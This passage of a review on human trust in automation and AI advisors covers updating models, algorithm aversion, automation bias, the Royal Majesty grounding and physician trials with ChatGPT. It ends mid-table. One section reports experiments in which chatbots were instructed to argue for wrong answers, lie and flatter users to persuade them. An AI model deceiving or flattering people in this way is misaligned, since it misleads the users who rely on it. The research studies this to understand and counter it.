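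Muir, Lee and Moray did the classic experiments on how trust changes, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes one that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Operators ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked, and fell sharply when a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40.

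Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral thesis covering four experiments with the plant, found that faults went on affecting trust for several trials. Lee and See describe the effect as exponential, largest right after the fault and smaller on each later trial. After a temporary fault, trust fell and then gradually recovered, though not fully. After a lasting fault, it kept falling until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it.

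Trust may not have recovered fully because operators who switch to manual control can't see whether the automatic controller is working again. This problem is less serious for an aid that only gives advice. A doctor who has stopped following a diagnostic program can still see its answers and notice when they turn out to be right.

Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error. That makes sense, because an operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers 10% too little, but not for one that is sometimes slightly off. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even when the plant's output didn't suffer. But a fault in one controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar, independent controllers.

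A later study did not replicate one well-known result from these experiments. Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that trust in a machine is based first on faith, then on the machine's dependability, and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

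### Trust compared with self-confidence

People who lose trust in an automatic controller may keep using it because they trust themselves even less, so Lee and Moray (1994) also asked operators how confident they were in their own manual control. Operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise.

Suppose an operator rates trust in the pump controller at 7 and self-confidence at 5. If a fault lowers trust to 6, the operator keeps using the controller, but if it lowers trust to 4, the operator takes over. Reliance can therefore stay steady through several small faults and then drop suddenly. Two operators who start with almost the same trust can also end up with very different levels of it, because one who leaves the controller on sees it work and trusts it more, while one who switches it off gets no evidence that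 would restore trust.

In Lee's thesis, a statistical model based on trust and self-confidence explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. These figures are high for research on human behaviour, but they can't be attributed to trust and self-confidence alone, because the model also included each operator's general bias for or against automation.

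Relying on whichever partner seems better, the "best decides" strategy from the baggage example, works well if people judge both partners correctly, but they often misjudge themselves. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation's performance was based on the participants' own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs, yet participants had more confidence in themselves. In another study, students were more confident than professional pilots and less willing to hand tasks to automation, which they tended to distrust.

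Self-confidence also affects how people react to errors. When a car navigation system made mistakes, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it and relied on it less than drivers in an unfamiliar one. Drivers who know the streets can recognise a bad route and know a good alternative.

### A rule for updating trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model trust with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

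trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. (In the full model, trust follows a Beta probability distribution, and this ratio is its average.) In one illustration, Guo and Yang add 20 for each success and 50 for each failure. Suppose someone starts with α = 100 and β = 50.

| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
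| Success | 120 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Success | 140 | 50 | 0.74 |
| Failure | 140 | 100 | 0.58 |
| Seven more successes | 280 | 100 | 0.74 |

One failure wipes out the gains from both successes and more, and it takes seven successes in a row to repair the damage.

The heavier weight on failures explains only part of this. If successes and failures both had a weight of 20, a success would raise this person's trust only from 0.67 to 0.71, while a failure would lower it to 0.59. People who expect an aid to succeed learn more from a failure than from another success. So a sharp drop in trust after an error doesn't prove that people overreact to errors.

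To test for overreaction, researchers have to estimate the two weights. Guo and Yang did this with data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat detection was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most people, failures had the larger weight. The model's predictions of trust were typically off by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. People differed a lot, and Guo and Yang sort them into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers".

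The larger weight matters even after long experience. If an aid has reliability r, trust eventually settles at

r × (success weight) / [r × (success weight) + (1 − r) × (failure weight)]

With equal weights, trust settles at r, the aid's reliability. With weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, trust in a 90% aid settles at 18 / (18 + 5) = 0.78, and trust in a 70% aid settles at 14 / (14 + 15) = 0.48. More experience will not close the gap between trust and reliability, because every new failure counts too much. But trust ratings are not percentages, so this gap alone doesn't prove undertrust.

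The model also ignores the order of events. Ten failures followed by forty successes produce the same trust as forty successes followed by ten failures. According to Lee and See, however, people trust and use an aid less if it starts out unreliable, even after it improves, whereas their trust is more resilient when reliability starts high and then declines. The model can't reproduce this difference because it assumes that people see every success, including those of an aid they have stopped using.

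### Errors on easy cases

Madhavan and colleagues found that people lose more trust in an automated aid when it fails on cases they find easy themselves. A radiologist who overlooks an obvious fracture would probably overlook subtle ones too, so people reasonably take an error on an easy case as a sign of general incompetence. But this inference can fail for a machine, because cases that are easy for people can be hard for a program.

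People also notice an aid's mistakes more easily on easy cases. When the aid makes a mistake on a hard case, a person without an answer key may never find out. People can therefore lose trust in an aid over mistakes they would have caught anyway, yet still trust it after mistakes that mislead them.

For example, suppose a doctor judges 100 scans, 50 easy and 50 hard, and is right on all the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones. Two aids, A and B, are each right on 90 scans. Aid A makes all ten of its errors on easy scans, and aid B makes all ten on hard scans. The doctor can get every scan right with aid A by ignoring it on easy scans and following it on hard ones. The same policy with aid B gets 90 right. But the doctor will notice all ten of aid A's errors and may not notice any of aid B's, and so will lose more trust in aid A even though it is more useful.

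Yang and colleagues showed 150 pictures to 75 people and then tested their memory with 40 pairs, each containing one picture from the set. For each pair, people chose a picture, saw a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid.

Wrong recommendations lowered trust more than right ones raised it. A wrong recommendation also lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong, even though the aid had made the same mistake either way. Yang and colleagues call this an outcome bias. Right recommendations raised trust more when the person's own first answer had been wrong.

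Wrong recommendations also reduced trust more when the person's first answer had been right, which is consistent with the easy-error effect. But this difference was only marginally significant, and a right first answer can be a lucky guess rather than a sign that the case was easy.

### Expecting machines to be perfect

According to Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), people who expect a machine to be nearly perfect react harshly to its errors because even an occasional one comes as a shock. Lee and See cite earlier work by the same group in which expecting perfect performance led people to stop using automation once they found it made mistakes. People were more likely to disuse automated aids than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated ones.

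The updating rule suggests how this can be consistent with the finding that trust is more resilient when an aid starts out reliable. Someone with α = 1,000 and β = 50 has a trust of 0.95 based on long experience, and a failure lowers it only to 0.91. Someone with α = 100 and β = 5 also has a trust of 0.95, but it rests mostly on an assumption about machines, and the same failure lowers it to 0.65. So an error can reduce trust much less when that trust comes from a long record of good performance than when it comes mostly from reputation.

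In an influential 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, which were either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it less often, even though it was more accurate on average than the human. They were more forgiving of human mistakes, a pattern known as algorithm aversion.

Human advisors can lose trust through visible errors too. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human advisor, who sometimes failed to notice an invalid choice. People trusted the advisor less after an error, even though every schedule was correct in the end. In some versions an AI assistant caught the error, but people did not trust the assistant more for it. Catching someone else's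 mistake may therefore be a poor way for an aid to build trust, although each participant saw only one interaction.

### When people prefer algorithms

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people who hadn't seen an algorithm's record relied more on advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. Many researchers have nevertheless cited Dietvorst and colleagues as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise their estimate. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, labelled as coming either from an algorithm or from other people. The table shows the average weight people gave the advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

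| Task | Advice labelled "algorithm" | Advice labelled "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how attractive someone would find a date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give *less* weight to the algorithm, by 0.14.

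These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Participants in the 2015 experiments either preferred the algorithm or had no preference before they saw how it performed. Logg and colleagues gave no feedback, so their participants never saw the algorithm fail. People can start out in favour of an algorithm and turn against it once they see its mistakes. They don't always do so, though. Logg and colleagues mention an older study by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice after it had erred.

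Whether people rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues let people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose the algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. They were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but more confident in themselves than in another participant. Some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgment.

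Expertise can strengthen this preference for one's own judgement. Logg and colleagues compared 301 people recruited online with 70 professionals in US national security, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whether from people or an algorithm. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online group, who gave it more weight.

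People can prefer algorithms to human advisors and still use them too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that averaged the estimates of 314 people. The ideal weight for one person's advice is about 0.5, and people gave it 0.24. The ideal weight for the average of 314 people is close to 1, but people gave it only 0.34. They relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but fell further short of the ideal weight. The experiments on dots and baggage showed the same pattern, with people getting the least out of the best aids.

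### Chatbots that were always right or always wrong

People have little basis for judging numerical advice besides the advisor's record. A chatbot can also explain itself and answer objections, which might help people notice when it is wrong or might make its mistakes more convincing. Jones and colleagues tested this in experiments where people had a series of conversations with a chatbot that was right always, half the time or never.

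All four experiments used the procedure described earlier. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, then discussed five of them with an advisor that argued for an assigned answer. The first four conversations established the advisor's track record. In every group, it agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. It always disagreed on the fifth question.

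Students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 students in Experiment 2 didn't. In both, the last question was one the student felt unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get this feedback or not. Its last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often students adopted the chatbot's answer to the last question after a conversation.

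| Last question | Feedback | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Student confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied more on the chatbot with the better record, but without it the record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people preferred the chatbot that had been wrong.

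Learning from the chatbot's perfect record hurt the students here. When it told them something false, 67% of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. An advisor's record can't show which of its answers are its rare mistakes.

Some students in Experiment 3 received only a one-line hint that named the chatbot's answer. They adopted the answer much less often than students who talked with the chatbot. Among those given hints and feedback, 25% adopted it if earlier hints had always been right and 6% if they had always been wrong. On the main measure, a good record helped hints and conversations by a similar amount. People therefore seem to have treated the record as a simple statistic, and the conversation made the chatbot more persuasive whatever its record. Flattery may have contributed, since chatbots that flattered the student in their opening message were more persuasive.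 However, the researchers didn't assign flattery at random.

Experiment 4 compared chatbots with human advisors. All 263 decision-makers were recruited online and received feedback. On the last question, people adopted the chatbot's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference wasn't significant. The human advisors' explanations may have damaged their credibility even when feedback confirmed their answers. They often couldn't explain why their assigned answers were right, and even when they argued for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbots.

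Trust in the chatbots was high from the start. In Experiment 4, people deferred to the chatbot in 83% of their first disagreements with it, before it had any record. After it had given four correct answers, the rate was 90%, which was not a significant increase. When Jones and colleagues adjusted for how often the chatbot was right in these disagreements, they found a rise from 74% to 90%. Experience mostly affected trust in these chatbots by reducing it when they failed. This fits the idea that people begin with high expectations of machines, and it means that someone who never discovers a bad chatbot's failures will keep trusting it.

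### Why people didn't learn without feedback

The students without feedback did notice some of the errors. In Experiment 2, when the chatbot disagreed with a student on the first question, it persuaded the student 88% of the time if it was arguing for the correct answer and 54% if it wasn't. After the experiment, students also estimated that the always-right chatbot had made fewer false statements than the others. But they didn't use this knowledge on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

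The updating rule adds to α after a success and to β after a failure, so it works only if the person knows which one happened. A student who wins an argument with the chatbot but never sees the right answer may treat the exchange as a difference of opinion rather than a failure by the chatbot.

People who don't know the correct answers can still judge an aid by how often it agrees with them. Suppose someone is right on 80% of two-option questions, and the aid's errors are independent of theirs. An aid that is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of questions, while one that is right 60% of the time will agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. Over enough questions, they can tell the two aids apart. This only works for people who know something about the subject, since someone who is right half the time will agree with both aids on 50% of questions. An aid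 that shares the person's mistakes will also seem more accurate than it is.

Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue by having every chatbot agree with the student exactly twice in the first four conversations. The questions were also so hard that students got only about half of them right. The experiments therefore don't show that people can never learn an advisor's quality without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people did, including one by Yaniv and Kleinberger about the dates of historical events. Someone who doesn't know when the US Constitution was signed can still see that 1450 is a bad guess. Wrong answers to two-option questions are rarely so obvious, and a fluent chatbot can make them sound reasonable.

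Self-confidence gave people only limited protection against false arguments. Across the experiments, people who were 50% confident were about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. When people were 90% confident, the chatbot did about 17 percentage points better arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so people who decide whether to rely on an aid by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves will often choose badly on questions like these.

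Even with feedback, people couldn't tell why a chatbot was wrong. In Experiment 1, students who had seen the always-wrong chatbot fail four times thought it about equally likely that it was making honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). The reason matters because people can learn to avoid topics where an honest advisor is weak, but a deceptive one may choose when to mislead.

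The results may not carry over to ordinary use. The researchers told the chatbots to argue for assigned answers and allowed them to lie, whereas in ordinary use most chatbot errors are unintentional and chatbots don't always disagree with the user. People also had only five short conversations in one sitting. Feedback outside the laboratory is rarely all or nothing, since people may learn the truth weeks later or from a source they don't fully trust. The two experiments that withheld feedback used students at a single US university, whose average age was about 21. The older adults in Experiment 4 always received feedback, so it is unknown whether they would be better than the students at noticing a bad advisor without it.

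## Why people rely too much: reduced monitoring and automation bias

People who get no feedback have little chance of recognizing a bad advisor. But people also follow wrong advice, or overlook problems the advisor has missed, even when the evidence against the advisor is available to them. Researchers describe two ways this happens.

Operators show *complacency* when they stop checking a process because the automation has handled it well and other work needs their attention. They show *automation bias* when they accept the aid's answer instead of looking for evidence themselves. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is a failure to act on a problem because the aid raised no alarm, such as when a doctor overlooks a fracture because the program marked nothing. A *commission error* is following wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against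 it, such as when a doctor diagnoses a fracture in a healthy bone because the program marked one.

### Monitoring while doing other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. They had 40 people work on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. People steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

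After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. So they could notice the failures but stopped looking for them when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

This experiment compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability changed, although it is often taken to show that people neglect good automation. Some people in the constant condition had a routine that was consistently poor. The eye-tracking experiment by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey is better evidence about how the quality of automation affects monitoring, because students had to give the engines more attention when the engine alarm missed the most problems.

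### Omission and commission errors in one experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students kept a target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and map were always right.

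Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. The table shows how many events of each type students handled correctly. Some of its figures were calculated from the reported averages by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
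|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Across all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, but they did worse on the twelve events on which the aid failed. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of those twelve events but not of the full set.

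The same figures give a rough estimate of how many errors an aid like this can make before it does more harm than good. Students gained about 0.13 correct responses for each event on which the aid was right, and lost about 0.52 for each event on which it was wrong. The gains outweigh the losses as long as the aid's error rate is below

gain per right case / (gain per right case + loss per wrong case) = 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.52) = 20%

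This assumes that people would behave the same way at any error rate. In practice they would probably check a worse aid more often.

The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they thought it announced only 81%, and they also underestimated how often its instructions were right. They therefore relied on the aid too much without trusting it too much. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they knew the aid was fallible but still left the monitoring to it.

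Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs to test whether a second person would help. The second person, the co-pilot, was supposed to help monitor the instruments but also had multiplication problems to do. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors made 2.59 commission errors out of six on average, compared with 3.84 for those given the usual training, but the teaching had no effect on omission errors. This may be because a wrong instruction gives people a definite moment to check, which a missing announcement doesn't.

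### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that complacency and automation bias both occur because operators shift their attention away from the raw information. How much they shift it depends on the automation (how reliable and consistent it is), the person (including how much they trust it) and the situation (especially how much other work there is). The habit gets stronger as long as nothing goes wrong, because the operator has no reason to look more closely, and it weakens when the operator notices a failure.

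By this account, an operator can make the same error by not looking at a gauge or by looking at it without taking in the reading. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they know what the operator looked at. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a task that records this. People supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while an aid diagnosed its faults. Each reading stayed hidden until the person clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. Checking most diagnoses required two to four readings.

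In two earlier studies using this kind of task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings needed to check it. Among participants who did open all the readings, only a minority followed the wrong diagnosis. Incomplete checking therefore explains most of the commission errors in those studies, as the attention account predicts.

Some people follow a wrong aid even after opening the reading that contradicts it. Manzey and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that some of these people see the contradiction but discount it, deciding for some reason that the aid is more likely to be right. Others pay so little attention to the reading that they don't notice the contradiction, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". Telling people to check more often would not help either group much.

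### The first failure

If people check an aid less the longer it works well, they should respond worst when a very reliable aid fails for the first time. This is called the *first-failure effect*. The more reliable the aid, the longer operators are likely to work with it before they see it fail. After 100 cases with an aid that is right 99% of the time, 37% of operators will have seen no errors (0.99¹⁰⁰). With a 90% aid, almost every operator will have seen at least one.

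In the earlier life-support studies, people who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a period of good performance did. Trust ratings also change more after a failure than after good performance. The first failure is therefore especially dangerous, because the operator has not yet seen the aid fail, which is the experience that would most encourage them to check.

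### How often should an operator check?

Checking a good aid less often can be the best use of limited attention. Moray and Inagaki (2000) made this objection to research on complacency. They argued that a missed failure doesn't prove an operator was complacent, because even an ideal monitor can't look at everything at once and will miss some failures. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that the operator checked less often than they should have.

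A simple model shows how often that is. Suppose an aid fails *r* times per hour on average, and each failure continues until the operator checks. One check costs *c*, an unnoticed failure costs *h* per hour, and the operator checks every *T* hours. A failure begins, on average, halfway between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours. The total cost per hour is

c / T + r × h × T / 2

and the interval that minimises it is

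T = √(2c / (r × h))

Suppose a check takes one minute, and an hour of unnoticed failure does as much harm as losing 200 minutes of the operator's time. If the aid fails once every 100 hours, the operator should check every hour, and the average failure will go unnoticed for 30 minutes. If a better aid fails once every 10,000 hours, the operator should check only every ten hours, and the average failure will go unnoticed for five hours.

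This ideal operator takes ten times as long to notice when the better aid fails, but that aid fails so rarely that the total time lost to unnoticed failures over 10,000 hours falls from 50 hours to five. So a first-failure effect alone is not evidence of complacency. The students in the chemical-plant experiment faced the same trade-off between checking alarms and completing orders.

The experiment by Skitka and colleagues gives some reason to think that people check too little even by this standard. Students with the aid missed more of the unannounced events and gained nothing that the researchers could measure. If they had looked at the gauges less to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it didn't improve significantly. They also found the work just as difficult and reported putting in as much effort.

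The life-support task sets a clearer standard for complete verification, because the researchers know which readings each diagnosis requires. But whether it is worth opening four readings every time still depends on how often the aid is wrong and what else the operator could be doing.

### The Royal Majesty

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in June 1995 shows what can happen when a crew checks too little. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was off course for more than 34 hours before the crew noticed. That is ten hours longer than the figure in Lee and See's review.

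The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June. Within an hour, the cable to its satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came loose. The GPS receiver then switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and compass heading without accounting for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters. "SOL" meant that it had no valid satellite position. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect this change, so it kept steering by the estimated position. Wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west, while the map on the bridge showed it on its planned course.

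Officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the same GPS receiver, so the plots could not reveal the error. They also relied on an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's estimate by more than 200 metres. After the fault, the receiver and the autopilot both calculated position from the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions always agreed and the alarm never sounded.

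On the second evening, the chief officer expected to pass the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He saw a buoy on radar at about the right time and place and assumed it was the right one, but it was probably a different buoy about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later said he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Lookouts reported red lights, which were on Nantucket Island, and then blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. At 22:25 the ship ran aground about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

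All three sources of error that Manzey and colleagues describe seem to have played a part. The officers did not properly compare the GPS position with the position from Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system that was working correctly. The second officer discounted the missing buoy because the GPS showed the ship on course. Every officer on watch testified that they had not seen the letters "DR" and "SOL", although they knew what the letters meant and read positions off the same small screen. They seem to have looked at the letters without seeing them, though officers under investigation also had a reason to say they had missed the letters rather than ignored them.

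The NTSB suggests that after three and a half years of reliable service, the crew may have thought a second source of position unnecessary. That was at least defensible in the open ocean, where an error of a few miles does little harm, but by the last evening they were checking far too little by any reasonable standard. In the model above, operators should check more often when an unnoticed failure would do more harm, and the potential harm rises steeply near shoals. Checking would also have taken little effort, because the Loran-C receiver was in the chart room where the officers plotted their hourly positions.

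The NTSB blamed the design of the bridge system and the cruise line's training as well as the officers. The installer had not connected the GPS receiver to a louder external alarm. Someone had left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero metres, and the usual setting of three metres might have warned the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, adds that the company had not bought the manufacturer's training. The second officer had learned the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it under supervision in routine conditions, so he probably had very little experience of malfunctions.

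### Physicians given wrong advice on purpose

Ship's officers in 1995 were new to this kind of automation, and most of the experiments above used students. Recent trials have tested whether medical training or training in using AI protects people from automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, if they wished. About half received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted serious mistakes into some of the suggestions the others received. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

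A newsletter by Patel reports that physicians who could see error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose suggestions were wrong in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. The second group's first-choice diagnoses were also 18.3 percentage points less accurate. If the errors lowered reasoning scores only in the three cases that contained them, the overall drop of 11.6 points implies an average drop of about 23 points in those three.

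Patel describes this as a loss caused by exposure to AI, but both groups had access to AI. The group with error-free suggestions may have scored well partly because the suggestions helped. The trial shows that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, as would anyone who used the advice at all. The trial would have needed a third group without AI to show that wrong advice made physicians do worse than they would have done alone.

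Other experiments have compared wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without advice. According to the review, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this figure probably refers to odds rather than probability. Manzey and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. The pilots did worse with wrong information from an aid than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the aid was wrong. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was.

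Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
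|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. This experiment also had no comparison without advice, so the difference between each group's accuracy with right and wrong suggestions could partly reflect help from the right ones. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, suggests that this help goes mainly to less experienced doctors. Lists of possible diagnoses from a language model significantly improved their performance but not that of specialists, and biased outputs markedly reduced the improvement.

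The error rates in these trials were high by design, with wrong suggestions in half of the cases in the ChatGPT trial and in 30% of the later mammograms. Doctors used to a more accurate program may reasonably check suggestions less, and a short experiment gives them little time to find out that this program is worse. The drop therefore shows how much one wrong answer can affect a decision, but not how much harm such programs do overall. That also depends on how often they are wrong in practice and how much they help when they are right, as in the formula for the students' monitoring aid.

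If the attention account is right, doctors should do better when a cue shows them which cases to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the researchers had put serious errors into three of its recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light, based on the average judgment of three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning. Because they saw both cues together, the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the warnings about particular cases.

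## How the aid's own delay changes trust in it

The researchers in the last trial designed the cues that helped physicians. An aid's response time is also a cue, even though nobody designs it as one. A forecasting program that takes fifteen seconds to answer instead of one may seem either thorough or broken.

For decades, engineers treated an aid's delay mainly as something to reduce. The usual guidance is that a computer's response feels instantaneous within about 0.1 seconds, keeps the user's train of thought going within about one second, and loses their attention after about ten seconds. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, review this guidance and add that, according to Miller's early analysis of dialogue with computers, a pause of around four seconds can disrupt an exchange. These thresholds concern comfort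 and concentration rather than trust, since people can dislike a wait and still believe the answer.

### Three readings of a delay

Suppose a sales manager uses a program that usually forecasts next month's orders in one second, and today it takes ten.

The manager might take the delay as a sign that the machine is bad at forecasting or has a fault. If so, the manager should trust the forecast less, especially if forecasting seems easy for a computer. If the task seems hard, the delay should reduce trust less, because even a good machine might need ten seconds.

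The manager might instead take the delay as a sign of effort. People who judge how good something is by the work that went into it are using what psychologists call the *effort heuristic*. Kruger and colleagues (2004) told people that an artist had spent 18 hours on one painting and 4 hours on another, and people preferred whichever painting had supposedly taken longer. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one later attempt, by Ziano and colleagues (2023). They repeated two of the original experiments and reproduced the result of one, but found at best partial support for the other.

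People don't always take effort as a sign of quality. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) led some people to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Whether people inferred quality from effort depended on which belief they had in mind. For an aid, the relevant belief is how hard the task is. Kupor and colleagues found that people rated someone else's decision more highly when more thought had gone into it, but only if the decision was difficult. For easy decisions, extra thought tended to lower the rating, though not reliably. A slow aid should therefore gain trust on tasks that seem hard for a machine, and gain none or lose some on tasks that seem easy.

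The third possibility is that the manager thinks no worse of the forecast but doesn't want to wait for it. Waiting for advice is worthwhile if

gain in accuracy × cost of a mistake > delay × cost of time

For example, the baggage screener is right 80% of the time alone and 93% when copying the aid. If avoiding a mistake is worth a minute of work, the advice is worth 0.13 × 60 = 7.8 seconds, so the screener should wait five seconds for it but not ten. A screener who stops consulting a slow aid may therefore still trust it as much as before.

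| Reading of the delay | If the task seems easy for a machine | If the task seems hard for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of poor ability | Trust falls | Trust falls less, or not at all |
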